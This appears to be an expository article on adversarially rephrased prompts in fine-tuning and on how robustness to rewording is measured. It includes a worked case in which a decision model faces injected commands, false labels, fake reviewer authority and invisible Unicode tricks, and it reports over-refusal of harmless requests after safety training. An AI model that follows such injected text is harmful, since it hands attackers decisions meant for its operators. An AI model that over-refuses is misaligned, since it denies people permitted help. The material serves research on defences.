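# Adversarial prompt rephrasings in fine-tuning data and how language models generalise to new prompts

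## What rephrased training prompts are and what they are meant to achieve

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. People word the same request in many ways, and a model that handles one wording well may handle another badly. Training on rephrased prompts is one remedy. A developer takes requests with known right answers, words each one in several ways, and trains the model to give the right answer every time. The developer hopes the model will then respond to what people ask for regardless of how they word it, even when the wording was not in the training data. For example, the model should give the same total for a sum and refuse to help with a crime, however the request is worded.

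Changes in wording that look trivial can have a large effect. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), Google's PaLM 2-L solved 71.8% of a set of school maths problems with the instruction "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." It solved only 49.4% with an instruction that combined the two.

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. At that stage it only continues documents: given "What is the capital of France?", it may carry on with the same question about Germany, an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and it comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts $x$ with good answers $y$ and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that determine its output,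 to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $D$ is the training set. The quantity in brackets, the loss, is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as it falls. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward function $r$ scores them, and training maximises the average score:

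$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right].$$

According to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, the main difference between the two methods is that SFT learns from an expert's answers, while RL learns from the model's own. For rewording, it matters more that both methods draw their prompts from $D$ and that neither formula directly constrains the model's answers to prompts outside it.

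If every training prompt uses the same instruction, training does not penalise a model for relying on that instruction's exact wording. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, tested more than 450 prompts on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised accuracy overall, but accuracy still varied widely between prompts, and typically fewer than one in ten came close to the best score. In one pair of prompts, adding the word "Question" raised accuracy from about 67% to 86%.

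Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an account of what goes on inside. Each layer of the model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Write $h_0$ and $h_1$ for the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the right next word differ by at most

$$\lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y\mid h_0)\rVert \cdot \lVert h_1-h_0\rVert,$$

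which is how sharply the output reacts to the hidden state, times the distance between the two states. An image classifier that Liu and Chu examined drew pictures of the same class together through most of its layers. Language models did the reverse with prompts of the same meaning: in one 3-billion-parameter Llama model the distance grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70. A high ceiling does not prove a large gap, and the approximation is weakest exactly when the states are far apart. It is a reason to expect no guarantee of sameness, and a less convincing explanation of any particular failure.

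### Three sizes of shift

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) includes an arithmetic problem that can serve as a running example. A shop sells apples at 3 dollars each and oranges at 5 dollars each. John buys four apples and two oranges. How much does he spend? Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, correctly answers 22 dollars. It also answers correctly when given an ordinary rephrasing that asks for the total amount spent on four apples at 3 dollars apiece and two oranges at 5 dollars apiece.

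The same model fails when the prompt opens with "Suppose" and asks what the total would be if someone were to buy the fruit. An adversarial rephrasing is one that somebody writes or selects because the model does worse on it, so the "Suppose" version becomes adversarial once a developer picks it for that reason. It doesn't need to look hostile or strange. It is also adversarial only relative to a model. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, compared seven chat models and found almost no cases where all seven did worst on the same paraphrase. Kinds of rewording seem to carry over between models better than individual sentences do. When the kinds are ranked by how many correct answers they broke in each of the eight models that Thakur and colleagues tested, the rankings have an average correlation of 0.77.

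Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on many rewordings of this sum and of thousands like it, all in everyday prose. The developer could test whether the training worked in three ways.

The smallest shift is a new everyday wording of the sum, similar to those in the training set but not among them. A larger shift is a new kind of rewording. Thakur and colleagues also wrote the sum as a list of programming variables (apple_price = 3, and so on) followed by a formula, and Qwen3-8B got that wrong too. If a model was fine-tuned only on prose, its fine-tuning data didn't include this style. The largest shift is a new situation, meaning a different task or setting. For example, the model might run the shop's till through software tools, and have to look up the prices and charge John's card. Nobody has asked it to work out a sum, but it should still charge 22 dollars.

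Researchers call test data out-of-distribution when it differs systematically from the training data, but the term means little unless they also say how it differs. Wei and colleagues randomly split one pool of machine-written prompts, with eight training prompts for every test prompt. Their test prompts are held-out, meaning they were not used in training, but they come from the same writers under the same instructions, so they present new wordings rather than a new situation. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others whose tasks were absent from training. This is a new situation, though still fairly similar to training, because the tests are also short written questions with prompts from the same public collection.

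Whether a prompt counts as a new kind of rewording or only a new wording depends on how one sorts rewordings. Thakur and colleagues sort them by whether they change the style, the things named, the tone and context, or the organisation of the problem, and concede that a different grouping would change their results for these four categories. Any such scheme helps a developer judge coverage, which is the share of prompts met in use that the training data represents. Coverage limits what a developer can promise from training.

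### Three training objectives

Suppose there are $K$ ways of wording each request, and write $\ell_k(\theta)$ for the loss on wording $k$. A developer can then minimise any of three quantities, each averaged over all the requests in the training set:

$$\text{fixed wording: } \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_1(\theta)\right]$$

$$\text{average: } \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_k(\theta)\right]$$

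$$\text{worst case: } \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{k}\,\ell_k(\theta)\right]$$

In the example of John's fruit, using invented numbers, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 in the plain form, 0.8 in the ordinary rephrasing and 0.1 in the "Suppose" version. The corresponding losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 2.30. Training only on the plain form leaves little to improve, because the loss there is already 0.11. Training on the average of the three starts from a loss of 0.88, most of which comes from the "Suppose" version. Training on the worst case uses only the "Suppose" version's loss of 2.30.

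The average looks like a sensible compromise here because there are only three wordings. With 99 wordings at probability 0.9 and one at 0.1, the average loss is 0.13, barely above what it would be without the bad wording. The average can therefore be low despite a rare failure, as long as the model does well on most wordings. The worst-case loss can't be low if any wording fails, but it depends only on the wording with the highest loss. If training raises the "Suppose" version to 0.5 while the plain form slips from 0.9 to 0.6, the worst-case loss improves even though the model has become worse on the plain form.

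Training on a single fixed wording takes one forward pass (computing the answer's probability) and one backward pass (computing how to change the parameters) per request. Training on all $K$ wordings multiplies that by $K$. Sadrieh and Štefánik ran their single-wording baseline for five passes over the data to roughly match the number of updates in one pass over all the wordings. A developer can avoid the extra computation by sampling wordings to approximate the average over them. Wei and colleagues pick an instruction at random, train on it for a few steps, then pick another, so each update takes no more computation than it would with a fixed wording.

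Different wordings can also produce conflicting updates, which partly cancel out when averaged. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared the updates from different wordings and found conflicting directions on 57–64% of the parameters. The updates still pointed broadly the same way (a mean cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), so their training effects partly overlapped.

Minimising the loss on the worst-case wording is a min-max problem. An inner search finds the wording with the highest loss, and an outer step updates the model to lower that loss. If the developer has a list of ten wordings, each update takes ten forward passes and one backward pass. But nobody can list everything a person might write with the same meaning, so the developer has to search for the worst wording and may miss it. Each update can also make a different wording the worst, so the search has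 to be repeated.

There is a cheaper relative, which *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out for problems grouped by difficulty. It sorts prompts into $B$ groups with average losses $L_b$ and solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{q}\sum_{b=1}^{B} q_b L_b(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_b$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the worst group. If the groups were kinds of rewording, this would protect the worst kind on average, though not each request against its own worst wording.

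### Where the rephrasings come from

People can write rephrased prompts by hand. Sadrieh and Štefánik took theirs from PromptSource, a public collection of human-written templates that can be filled with any question from a dataset. One question asks whether someone was more likely unable to see a cinema screen because a couple was whispering behind them or because a tall person was in front. Some of its eight templates ask for a cause, while others offer a sentence to complete or present the question as an exercise. Writing templates by hand is slow and doesn't guarantee that they are good. For one dataset of questions to classify by topic, Sadrieh and Štefánik checked 18 templates manually and kept only 5.

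A second language model can reword prompts far more quickly than people can. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) covers nearly 54,000 questions, too many to reword by hand. Wei and colleagues used ten different models so that the prompts would not all reflect one model's tendencies. They gave some of the models no examples, accepting weaker prompts in exchange for variety. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 draft ten paraphrases of each request, which people then corrected.

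Neither source is designed to produce rephrasings that the model gets wrong. The simplest way to get these adversarial rephrasings is to generate many candidates, run the model on all of them and keep the ones it answers wrongly. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model to write them, starting from about 7,000 factual questions that a target model answers correctly. In the first stage, reinforcement learning rewards the small model for paraphrases that keep the question's meaning and differ from one another. In the second, a paraphrase earns a reward only if the target model's answer to it is wrong or inexact. In both stages, another language model checks whether the paraphrase keeps the meaning, and a paraphrase that fails scores zero. Training one such paraphrasing model took about 28 hours on eight data-centre GPUs, which is modest by industry standards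 but much more compute than prompting an existing model for paraphrases.

The last source of rephrasings uses no text. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) add a small vector $\delta$ to the model's hidden state partway through its layers and treat the result as an unwritten paraphrase. They had found that the worst paraphrases of a request tended to lie further from the original in the hidden state, although the link was loose (a correlation of 0.36 between distance and lost performance). An inner loop makes $\delta$ as large as it can while keeping the loss on the right answer within a set margin of its original value. An outer loop then holds $\delta$ fixed and trains the model to answer correctly with $\delta$ added. The inner loop therefore looks for the most distant paraphrase rather than the one with the highest loss. The method needs several rounds of computation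 per request but no paraphrase data. However, no one can read $\delta$ to check whether it still represents the same question, and a steady loss is only indirect evidence that it does.

### When a rephrasing changes the answer

All of this assumes that the reworded prompt has the same right answer as the original, but small edits can change the answer. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives several examples. Dropping "not" reverses an instruction, "club" and "nightclub" match only in some contexts, and "kicked the bucket" means dead while "still kicking" means alive. Thakur and colleagues note that "half an hour" can replace "30 minutes" but "72 hours" cannot replace "8 days". In John's case, changing "oranges at 5 dollars" to "oranges at 5 dollars more" raises the bill to 28 dollars. If the training set still lists 22, the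 model learns a wrong answer.

A paraphrase can make a problem easier without changing its answer. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 400 machine-written paraphrases, which rarely changed the numbers but could include part of the reasoning. In one problem, a character had five pen pals and stopped writing to two of them. The paraphrase mentioned "the remaining 3", so the subtraction was already done. Six of the 400 paraphrases broke off mid-sentence.

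Adversarial selection makes drift worse, because a rewording that changes the right answer looks the same as one that the model fails on. Suppose that 13 of 100 candidates have drifted, and that the model fails on 20 of the 87 faithful ones. Nearly all the drifted candidates will also count as failures when scored against the old answer. A developer who keeps only failures will therefore have about 33 prompts, of which about 13, or 39%, have the wrong label. A drift rate of 13% is plausible, since the judge that Yu and colleagues used passed 87% of their trained writer's paraphrases on one set of questions, and human annotators passed 83% on a sample of 100 questions.

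The check on meaning therefore has to come before the selection, and how strict to make it is a choice. Near-copies are safe to train on, but a model can learn little from them. When Qwen3-8B was simply asked to paraphrase the same set of questions, this judge found that it kept the meaning 99% of the time, largely because it stayed close to the original. Its paraphrases scored 0.48 on a measure of variety, against 0.93 for the trained writer.

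## How robustness to rewording is measured

After training a model on rephrased prompts, a developer wants to know whether it now handles unseen wordings better. The conclusion depends on how they combine the results, because the same answers can make a model look more robust by one measure and less robust by another.

Take a test set of $M$ requests, each worded in $K$ ways. Write $s_{ij}$ for the model's score on request $i$ in wording $j$, where 1 is right and 0 is wrong. The simplest measure is the average over everything:

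$$A=\frac{1}{MK}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{ij}.$$

Instruction sensitivity, as Choi (2026) defines it in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, is the standard deviation of a model's score across rephrasings of one instruction. If $a_j$ is the model's average score on all requests in wording $j$, then

$$S=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(a_j-A)^2}.$$

The worst score takes each request's lowest score and averages those:

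$$W_K=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\min_{j}\,s_{ij}.$$

When answers are simply right or wrong, $W_K$ is the share of requests that the model gets right in every wording.

The invented scores below show how these measures can give conflicting results. Each score is the percentage of requests that a model answers correctly in one of five wordings, before training or after one of three different training runs.

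| | Wordings 1–4 (each) | Wording 5 | Average | Sensitivity | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 40 | 80 | 22.4 | 40 |
| Run A | 98 | 38 | 86 | 26.8 | 38 |
| Run B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Run C | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Run A improves the average and makes the other two measures slightly worse. Run B lowers the average by ten points, but the model gets the same 70% of requests right in every wording. In run C, the model fails on a different fifth of the requests in each wording. Sensitivity is zero, the best possible score, and the average is unchanged, but the model answers no request correctly in all five wordings. A model that was always wrong would also have zero sensitivity, so sensitivity means little without the average.

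Something like run C happens in practice. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Paraphrasing usually moved average accuracy by less than 5 points. On one set, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 16.9% on the original wordings. It also scored 16.9% when they gave each question the model's most common grade (right, wrong or not attempted) across all wordings. The two grades differed for 23% of the questions, but accuracy stayed the same because the changes either cancelled out or were between a wrong answer and no answer.

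In 2024, Cao and colleagues built RobustAlpacaEval, an early benchmark that focuses on a model's score on the worst wording of each request. Each request has an original wording and ten paraphrases. GPT-4 Turbo estimates how likely the tested model's answer is to beat GPT-4 Turbo's own. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2% across all the wordings, 9.4% on the worst wording of each request and 54.9% on the best.

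A worst score can only stay the same or fall as wordings are added, so two worst scores are comparable only if $K$ is the same. If a model answers the same prompt differently each time, the lowest of eleven scores will be below the average even if the wording makes no difference. To avoid this, Faghih and colleagues turned off random sampling, so that differences between answers came from the prompts.

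### Counting repeated attempts

For harmful requests the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share that produce the unwanted behaviour. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can try more than once, so it matters how often at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If every attempt on request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the rate is

$$\text{ASR}_k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

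*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses the same formula for repeated attempts at solving a problem. In practice nobody knows $p_i$, only that $c_i$ of $N$ recorded attempts succeeded. Putting $c_i/N$ into the formula gives results that are too low on average. The standard estimator, whose uncertainty Milletarì and Kundu (2026) work out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $N$ recorded ones include at least one success:

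$$1-\binom{N-c_i}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}.$$

With two successes in ten attempts and $k=5$, this gives 78%, while the shortcut gives 67%.

The formula has to be applied to each request before averaging, because models with the same average success rate per attempt can differ over many attempts. Suppose two models both average 5%. In one, every request has a 5% chance per attempt, so at least one of 34 attempts succeeds 83% of the time. In the other, 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the rate stays at 5% however many attempts are made. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), how the rate grows over many attempts depends on how many requests have a chance of success just above zero.

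In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) saw this effect in two Llama 2 chat models. They gave each model 100 harmful requests, repeating each request 49 times under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% in nearly all settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the sampling became more random, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

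They also criticise an earlier comparison of two attack methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The higher figure was based on the best of 392 responses per request and the lower one on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures are very weak evidence of which method is better.

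### What a sound test needs

A better score after training can have causes other than robustness, and a good test rules out as many of them as it can.

The most obvious problem with a test of robustness to rewording is that it may resemble the training data. To prevent this, developers need to hold out whole kinds of rewording as well as individual wordings, and keep those kinds out of both the training set and the design of the method. They should report results for each kind separately, since a large gain on familiar kinds can hide the lack of any gain on others.

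Fine-tuning also gives a model practice at the task and the expected answer format, whether or not the examples are reworded. To separate these effects from those of rewording, the developer can train a second copy of the model as a control, using the same settings and the same number of examples but leaving the extra examples unaltered.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows why a control is useful. Adversarial fine-tuning cut the attack success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 11.5% to between 2% and 3% on one benchmark. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of attacks from 20–22% to 74–84%. A control run with the same amount of computation raised those refusals by only 8–10 percentage points, so most of the increase came from the adversarial data.

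The adversarial fine-tuning just described did very well on attack success, but it also raised refusals of ordinary harmless requests from 4.5% to 32–36%, which measuring attack success alone would have missed. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) points out that a model that refuses indiscriminately passes every safety measure the paper reports. A test of refusals therefore has to count over-refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and should include ordinary harmless requests too.

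Paraphrases that change a request's meaning spoil tests as well as training data, and the worst score is especially sensitive to them. If 2% of paraphrases change the meaning and each request has ten paraphrases, about 18% of requests have at least one that does. A model that answers the changed question correctly is then marked wrong on the whole request.

Faghih and colleagues discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether the rest asked for the same information, and another model to check that each version implied the other. Human annotators then agreed that the two versions asked the same thing for 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs. This agreement is high, but some paraphrases may still differ in meaning from the original.

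Language models alone are not reliable enough to screen paraphrases. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that they often accepted paraphrases so long or abstract that they resembled riddles. Choi screened the wordings by hand and fixed the list before testing any model. Fixing the list first also removes the temptation to drop wordings that give inconvenient results.

If one model writes both the training and the test rewordings, good results may only show familiarity with that model's prose. The test rewordings should come from a different writer, preferably not one of the models being tested. Two studies tested the same model that wrote their paraphrases. GPT-4.1-mini wrote and checked the paraphrases for Faghih and colleagues and was also one of the 13 models they tested. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases and was one of the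 34 models tested. Neither study trained a model on the paraphrases, so the risk is smaller, though a model might still follow its own phrasing more easily.

More wordings can't replace more requests. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of an average success rate over $M$ tasks, each attempted $N$ times, is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is a task's true success probability and $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\rho$ across tasks. Extra attempts shrink only the second term. The same goes for extra wordings: a hundred versions of each of 20 requests still cover only 20 requests. And even a large, careful test may misrepresent ordinary use if the model shows evaluation awareness, which means recognising that it is probably in a test.

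### A worked case

Khan and Akhil P ran a test with many of these features at Intel and published it in *Antares-Smaug* on 23 November 2026. They tested Laya, a decision model with 421 million parameters. A program gives Laya a question, a list of named options and a document such as a support ticket, and Laya returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The program may then act on the most probable option without anyone reading the ticket, so a customer who adds a sentence favouring one option might get the decision they want.

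The alterations in this test add text or change characters, so they aren't strictly rephrasings. But they don't change the right answer, and the question is still whether training carries over to unfamiliar alterations.

Khan and Akhil P applied 81 alterations to 566 items. They used 14 of these to find out which part of an attack causes its effect, and sorted the other 67 into 13 families. Four families were available for building defences: commands to choose an option, text that presents an option as the correct label, character noise such as typos, and irrelevant boilerplate. They held out the other nine, which included newly worded commands, false claims that a reviewer had confirmed an answer, and Unicode tricks that swap or insert characters in ways that people often can't see.

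They then fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 ordinary examples plus 761 extra ones. The extra examples were unchanged copies of existing ones in the control run, and the same 761 examples with attacks from the four families added in the main run. The table gives attack success for the two models, counting only items that both answer correctly when unaltered. Attacks using Unicode tricks or irrelevant text succeed if the model no longer answers correctly. The other attacks succeed only if the model picks the attacker's chosen option.

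| Alterations | Used in training? | Control | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and false labels | Yes | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| New commands, imitation chat markup, false authority | No | 33.4% | 3.4% |
| Disguised commands, long text promoting an option | No | 15.1% | 6.6% |
| Edited option descriptions, decoy options | No | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Unicode tricks, new irrelevant text | No | 25.4% | 20.2% |

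Training carried over very well to the held-out sentences in the second row, though the size of the effect should be judged against the control. Before any of this fine-tuning, those sentences steered the released model's answers 61% of the time, so comparing the trained model with the released one would have made the attack examples' effect look nearly twice as large as it was. The control's ordinary examples also included 109 with sentences that tried to steer the answer, so the 30-point gain over the control comes on top of whatever the model learned from those.

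The held-out sentences also closely resembled the training ones. Khan and Akhil P trained further models on one family at a time, and commands alone produced the same 30-point drop as all four families together. They conclude that the general form carried over, meaning a sentence in the text that names an option. This can't be the whole explanation, because training on irrelevant boilerplate, which contained no instructions, still produced a drop of about 16 points. Even so, the result means that "held-out family" covers a wide range of distances from the training data, and the held-out sentences in the second row are close to it.

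The last row combines two quite different things. Attack success for Unicode tricks alone fell by only 3 points, from about 35%. This small drop is weak evidence of poor generalisation, because the model trained only on character noise improved by just 5.8 points on character noise itself, so it had learned little that could have carried over.

Laya can't refuse, so the closest equivalent to counting over-refusals is checking accuracy on unaltered items. Accuracy was 1.9 points lower than the control's, with a 95% interval from 4.6 points lower to 0.5 points higher.

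The study also shows how much it helps to know the test in advance. Khan and Akhil P wrote two filters to clean up text before it reached an earlier fine-tuned version of Laya. They designed one using only the four build families and froze its code before seeing any held-out results. It reduced the success rate of Unicode tricks from 35% to 24%. They designed the other knowing the full list of families, and it reduced the rate to 1.5%. They label its results as informed and don't present them as a held-out test.

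All these figures are averages over fixed strings. Khan and Akhil P also considered an attacker who could try several held-out strings on each item and keep whichever worked best. For the model trained on all four families, the next table compares their results with two calculations.

| Strings tried per item | 1 | 5 | 10 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed success | 5% | 15% | 26% | 58% |
| Equal, independent chances | 5% | 24% | 42% | 84% |
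| Invented mixture of items | 5% | 16% | 26% | 57% |

The second row applies $1-(1-p)^k$ with $p=5.3\%$. This overestimates the danger because it assumes that each string's outcome is independent, when the outcomes are correlated. If several strings have failed on an item, the next is more likely to fail too, and many successful strings succeed on items where others already have.

The mixture in the last row shows that differences between items are enough to produce this pattern. It assumes that 6% of items fail under half of all strings, and that the other 94% fail under 2.3% of them. Other mixtures would also fit. Differences in strength between the strings can't explain the gap, because they would push the total above 84% if outcomes were independent.

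Correlation makes the attacker less successful, but 58% is still a high rate. Compared with the earlier fine-tuned version, training on attacks cut average success by more than three quarters (from 23% to 5%), but it cut success with the best of 34 strings by only a third (from 87% to 58%). An attacker who searched for new strings instead of choosing from a fixed list might do even better.

The figures may not transfer to other systems. Language models wrote all the texts and labels, every model tested shares one architecture, and each attack-trained model comes from a single training run. Most families contain five or fewer handwritten templates, and the same people wrote the build and held-out families. Laya is much smaller than a chat model and works differently, so the study is better evidence about how to test a defence than about how well adversarial training works in general.

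### When the scoring creates the sensitivity

Some apparent sensitivity comes from the way researchers mark answers. In an early study cited by Faghih and colleagues, Sclar and colleagues found that trivial formatting changes moved accuracy by up to 76 points. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity in such studies comes from rigid scoring. A program that looks for an exact phrase will reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Another common method compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options instead of checking a written answer.

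Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When they scored Google's Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions by comparing the probabilities it gave each answer option, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when the model wrote its answers and another language model judged whether they matched the correct ones. This method also made the ranking of the four open-weight models much more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

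A language-model judge wasn't essential, since on mathematics problems a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results. The measurement method can also affect conclusions about training. Choi found that one apparent rise in sensitivity to rewording after fine-tuning nearly vanished when the model had to choose between two fixed labels instead of writing one.

This is a strong correction to the older figures, but it applies better to averages than to individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, while the other 27% were marked right under some templates and wrong under others. On the hardest science benchmark, only 52% got the same verdict under every template. These results fit the hidden changes that Faghih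 and colleagues found.

Language-model judges are themselves sensitive to wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models judge the same answers under five versions of the instructions. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Repeating the same instructions gave a kappa of 0.89. Rewording them gave an average of 0.47 for checking answers against a reference and 0.28 for rating open-ended answers. Human annotators who received the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

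Hua and colleagues gave their judge model the correct answer, which makes judging easier, and a second judge model produced nearly the same results. For open-ended answers, though, a developer should keep the judging instructions identical before and after training, then repeat the comparison with other versions of those instructions.

Even a fixed judge can mislead if training changes how the model writes. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

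$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. One system has $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.30$, which gives a measured rate of 60%. The other has $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$, which gives 46%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge. Overall accuracy would look the same, so to detect this a developer has to check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand for both the original model and the trained one.

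## Tests of finished models with reworded prompts

The most direct way to test a trained model's sensitivity to wording is to reword its test questions and compare the scores. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using the published questions and five paraphrases of each, about 265,000 in all. Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, 28 models scored higher with the original wording than they usually did with a random mix of wordings, five scored about the same and one scored lower. Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

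Individual answers were less stable. Across the six wordings of a question, the average model changed its answer at least once on 15–30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. But a model can also answer consistently because it ignores the question. Six of the weakest models had almost identical scores, between 22% and 27% on every benchmark, close to chance, probably because they all picked the same option whatever the question.

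The order of the models changed much less than their scores. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, stayed above 0.9 on every benchmark, so fewer than about one in twenty pairs of models swapped places. Rankings were much less stable in *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), where a single kind of alteration, such as typos or added quotation marks, changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

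These results are compatible. The 34 models ranged from chance to 87% average accuracy, so a change of a few points rarely reversed their order. With six models, a single swap between neighbours changes the ranking but leaves the rank correlation at 0.94. Paraphrases were also among the mildest alterations that Romanou and colleagues tried. Rewording the prompts probably won't erase a large lead on a benchmark, but it may erase a lead of a point or two.

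Models score far lower when they have to get every wording of a problem right. Thakur and colleagues gave eight open-weight models about 20 rewordings of each of 1,500 problems. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school maths problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. A single failure is enough to rule out a problem, so Phi-4 could still have solved most of the rewordings.

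The result also depends on the language models that write the rewordings, check them and grade the answers. When Thakur and colleagues used other models for these jobs, the average share of problems whose answers went from right to wrong fell from 46% to between 34% and 36%. They did not compare the models' judgements with people's.

### Newer models

Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Romanou and colleagues also tested two stronger ones from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The most damaging of the three kinds of paraphrase tested lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of only 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. Typos, extra spaces and similar changes lowered their scores by up to 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which may have made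 them easier, since language models tend to standardise the text they reword.

Paraphrases designed to cause errors had a larger effect. Yu and colleagues used their trained paraphrasing model to reword three sets of questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly. A single paraphrase made GPT-5 answer wrongly 4.5–9.8% of the time, and in the worst case it got 12–25% of the questions wrong.

In the most recent study, *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including several of the strongest public ones. Their benchmark has 136 families of four easy prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. More than half of the families include images. Prompts within a family differ in names, clause order or visual details and may have different right answers, so they are close variants of a task rather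 than strict rephrasings. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) calls such variants "cousin prompts".

| Model | Correct on a single attempt | Correct on all four prompts, four attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra failed mostly on a few prompts, so its score fell by only about five points when all 16 attempts had to succeed. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right. On those prompts, the model was inconsistent even when the wording stayed the same.

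Among the 12 best models, most prompt families with any failures had only one prompt that caused them. A model could usually do the task but failed on a close variant. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one family of spatial problems, 15 of 18 models failed on the same variant, which suggests that it was harder than the others.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so these scores probably exaggerate how often current models fail on easy tasks. Much of the remaining weakness is on visual tasks. On families of mathematical and symbolic tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 attempts right 98.3% of the time. Longer reasoning also helped on these tasks, raising Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort.

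### Instructions absent from the training data

Outsiders rarely know which wordings a developer used in training, so for *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) chose Flan-T5, T0 and Alpaca, whose fine-tuning instructions are public. They recruited 36 graduate students in language processing, who wrote 319 new instructions for tasks from two benchmarks. They then compared these with suitable instructions from each model's training collection.

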